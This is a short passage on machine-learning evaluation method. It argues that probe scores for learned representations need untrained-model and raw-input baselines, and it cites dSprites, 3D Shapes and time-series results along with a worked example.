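But reverse predictivity still needs a baseline. On dSprites, the untrained copy scored 0.61 and the pretrained model scored 0.09. On 3D Shapes, the raw pixels scored 0.84. In such simple images, the known properties account for much of the variation in the input, so a network that barely transforms its input can score highly. The researchers therefore treat a high score as necessary but not sufficient for a representation to be linear under their strict definition.

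Random features also perform well on time series. In *Prompting Underestimates LLM Capability for Time Series Classification* (2026), a probe on random features averaged an F1 of 0.583, while probes on three language models that also accept images averaged 0.611, 0.649 and 0.672. In the sleep test by Jeon and colleagues, untrained copies of three encoders outscored the pretrained versions.

The conditional comparison should therefore also include an untrained copy of the model. For example, if the features alone score 0.70, adding the pretrained embedding raises the score to 0.78, and adding the untrained one raises it to 0.76, then pretraining accounts for only 0.02 of the 0.08 gain. The architecture with random weights provides the other 0.06.
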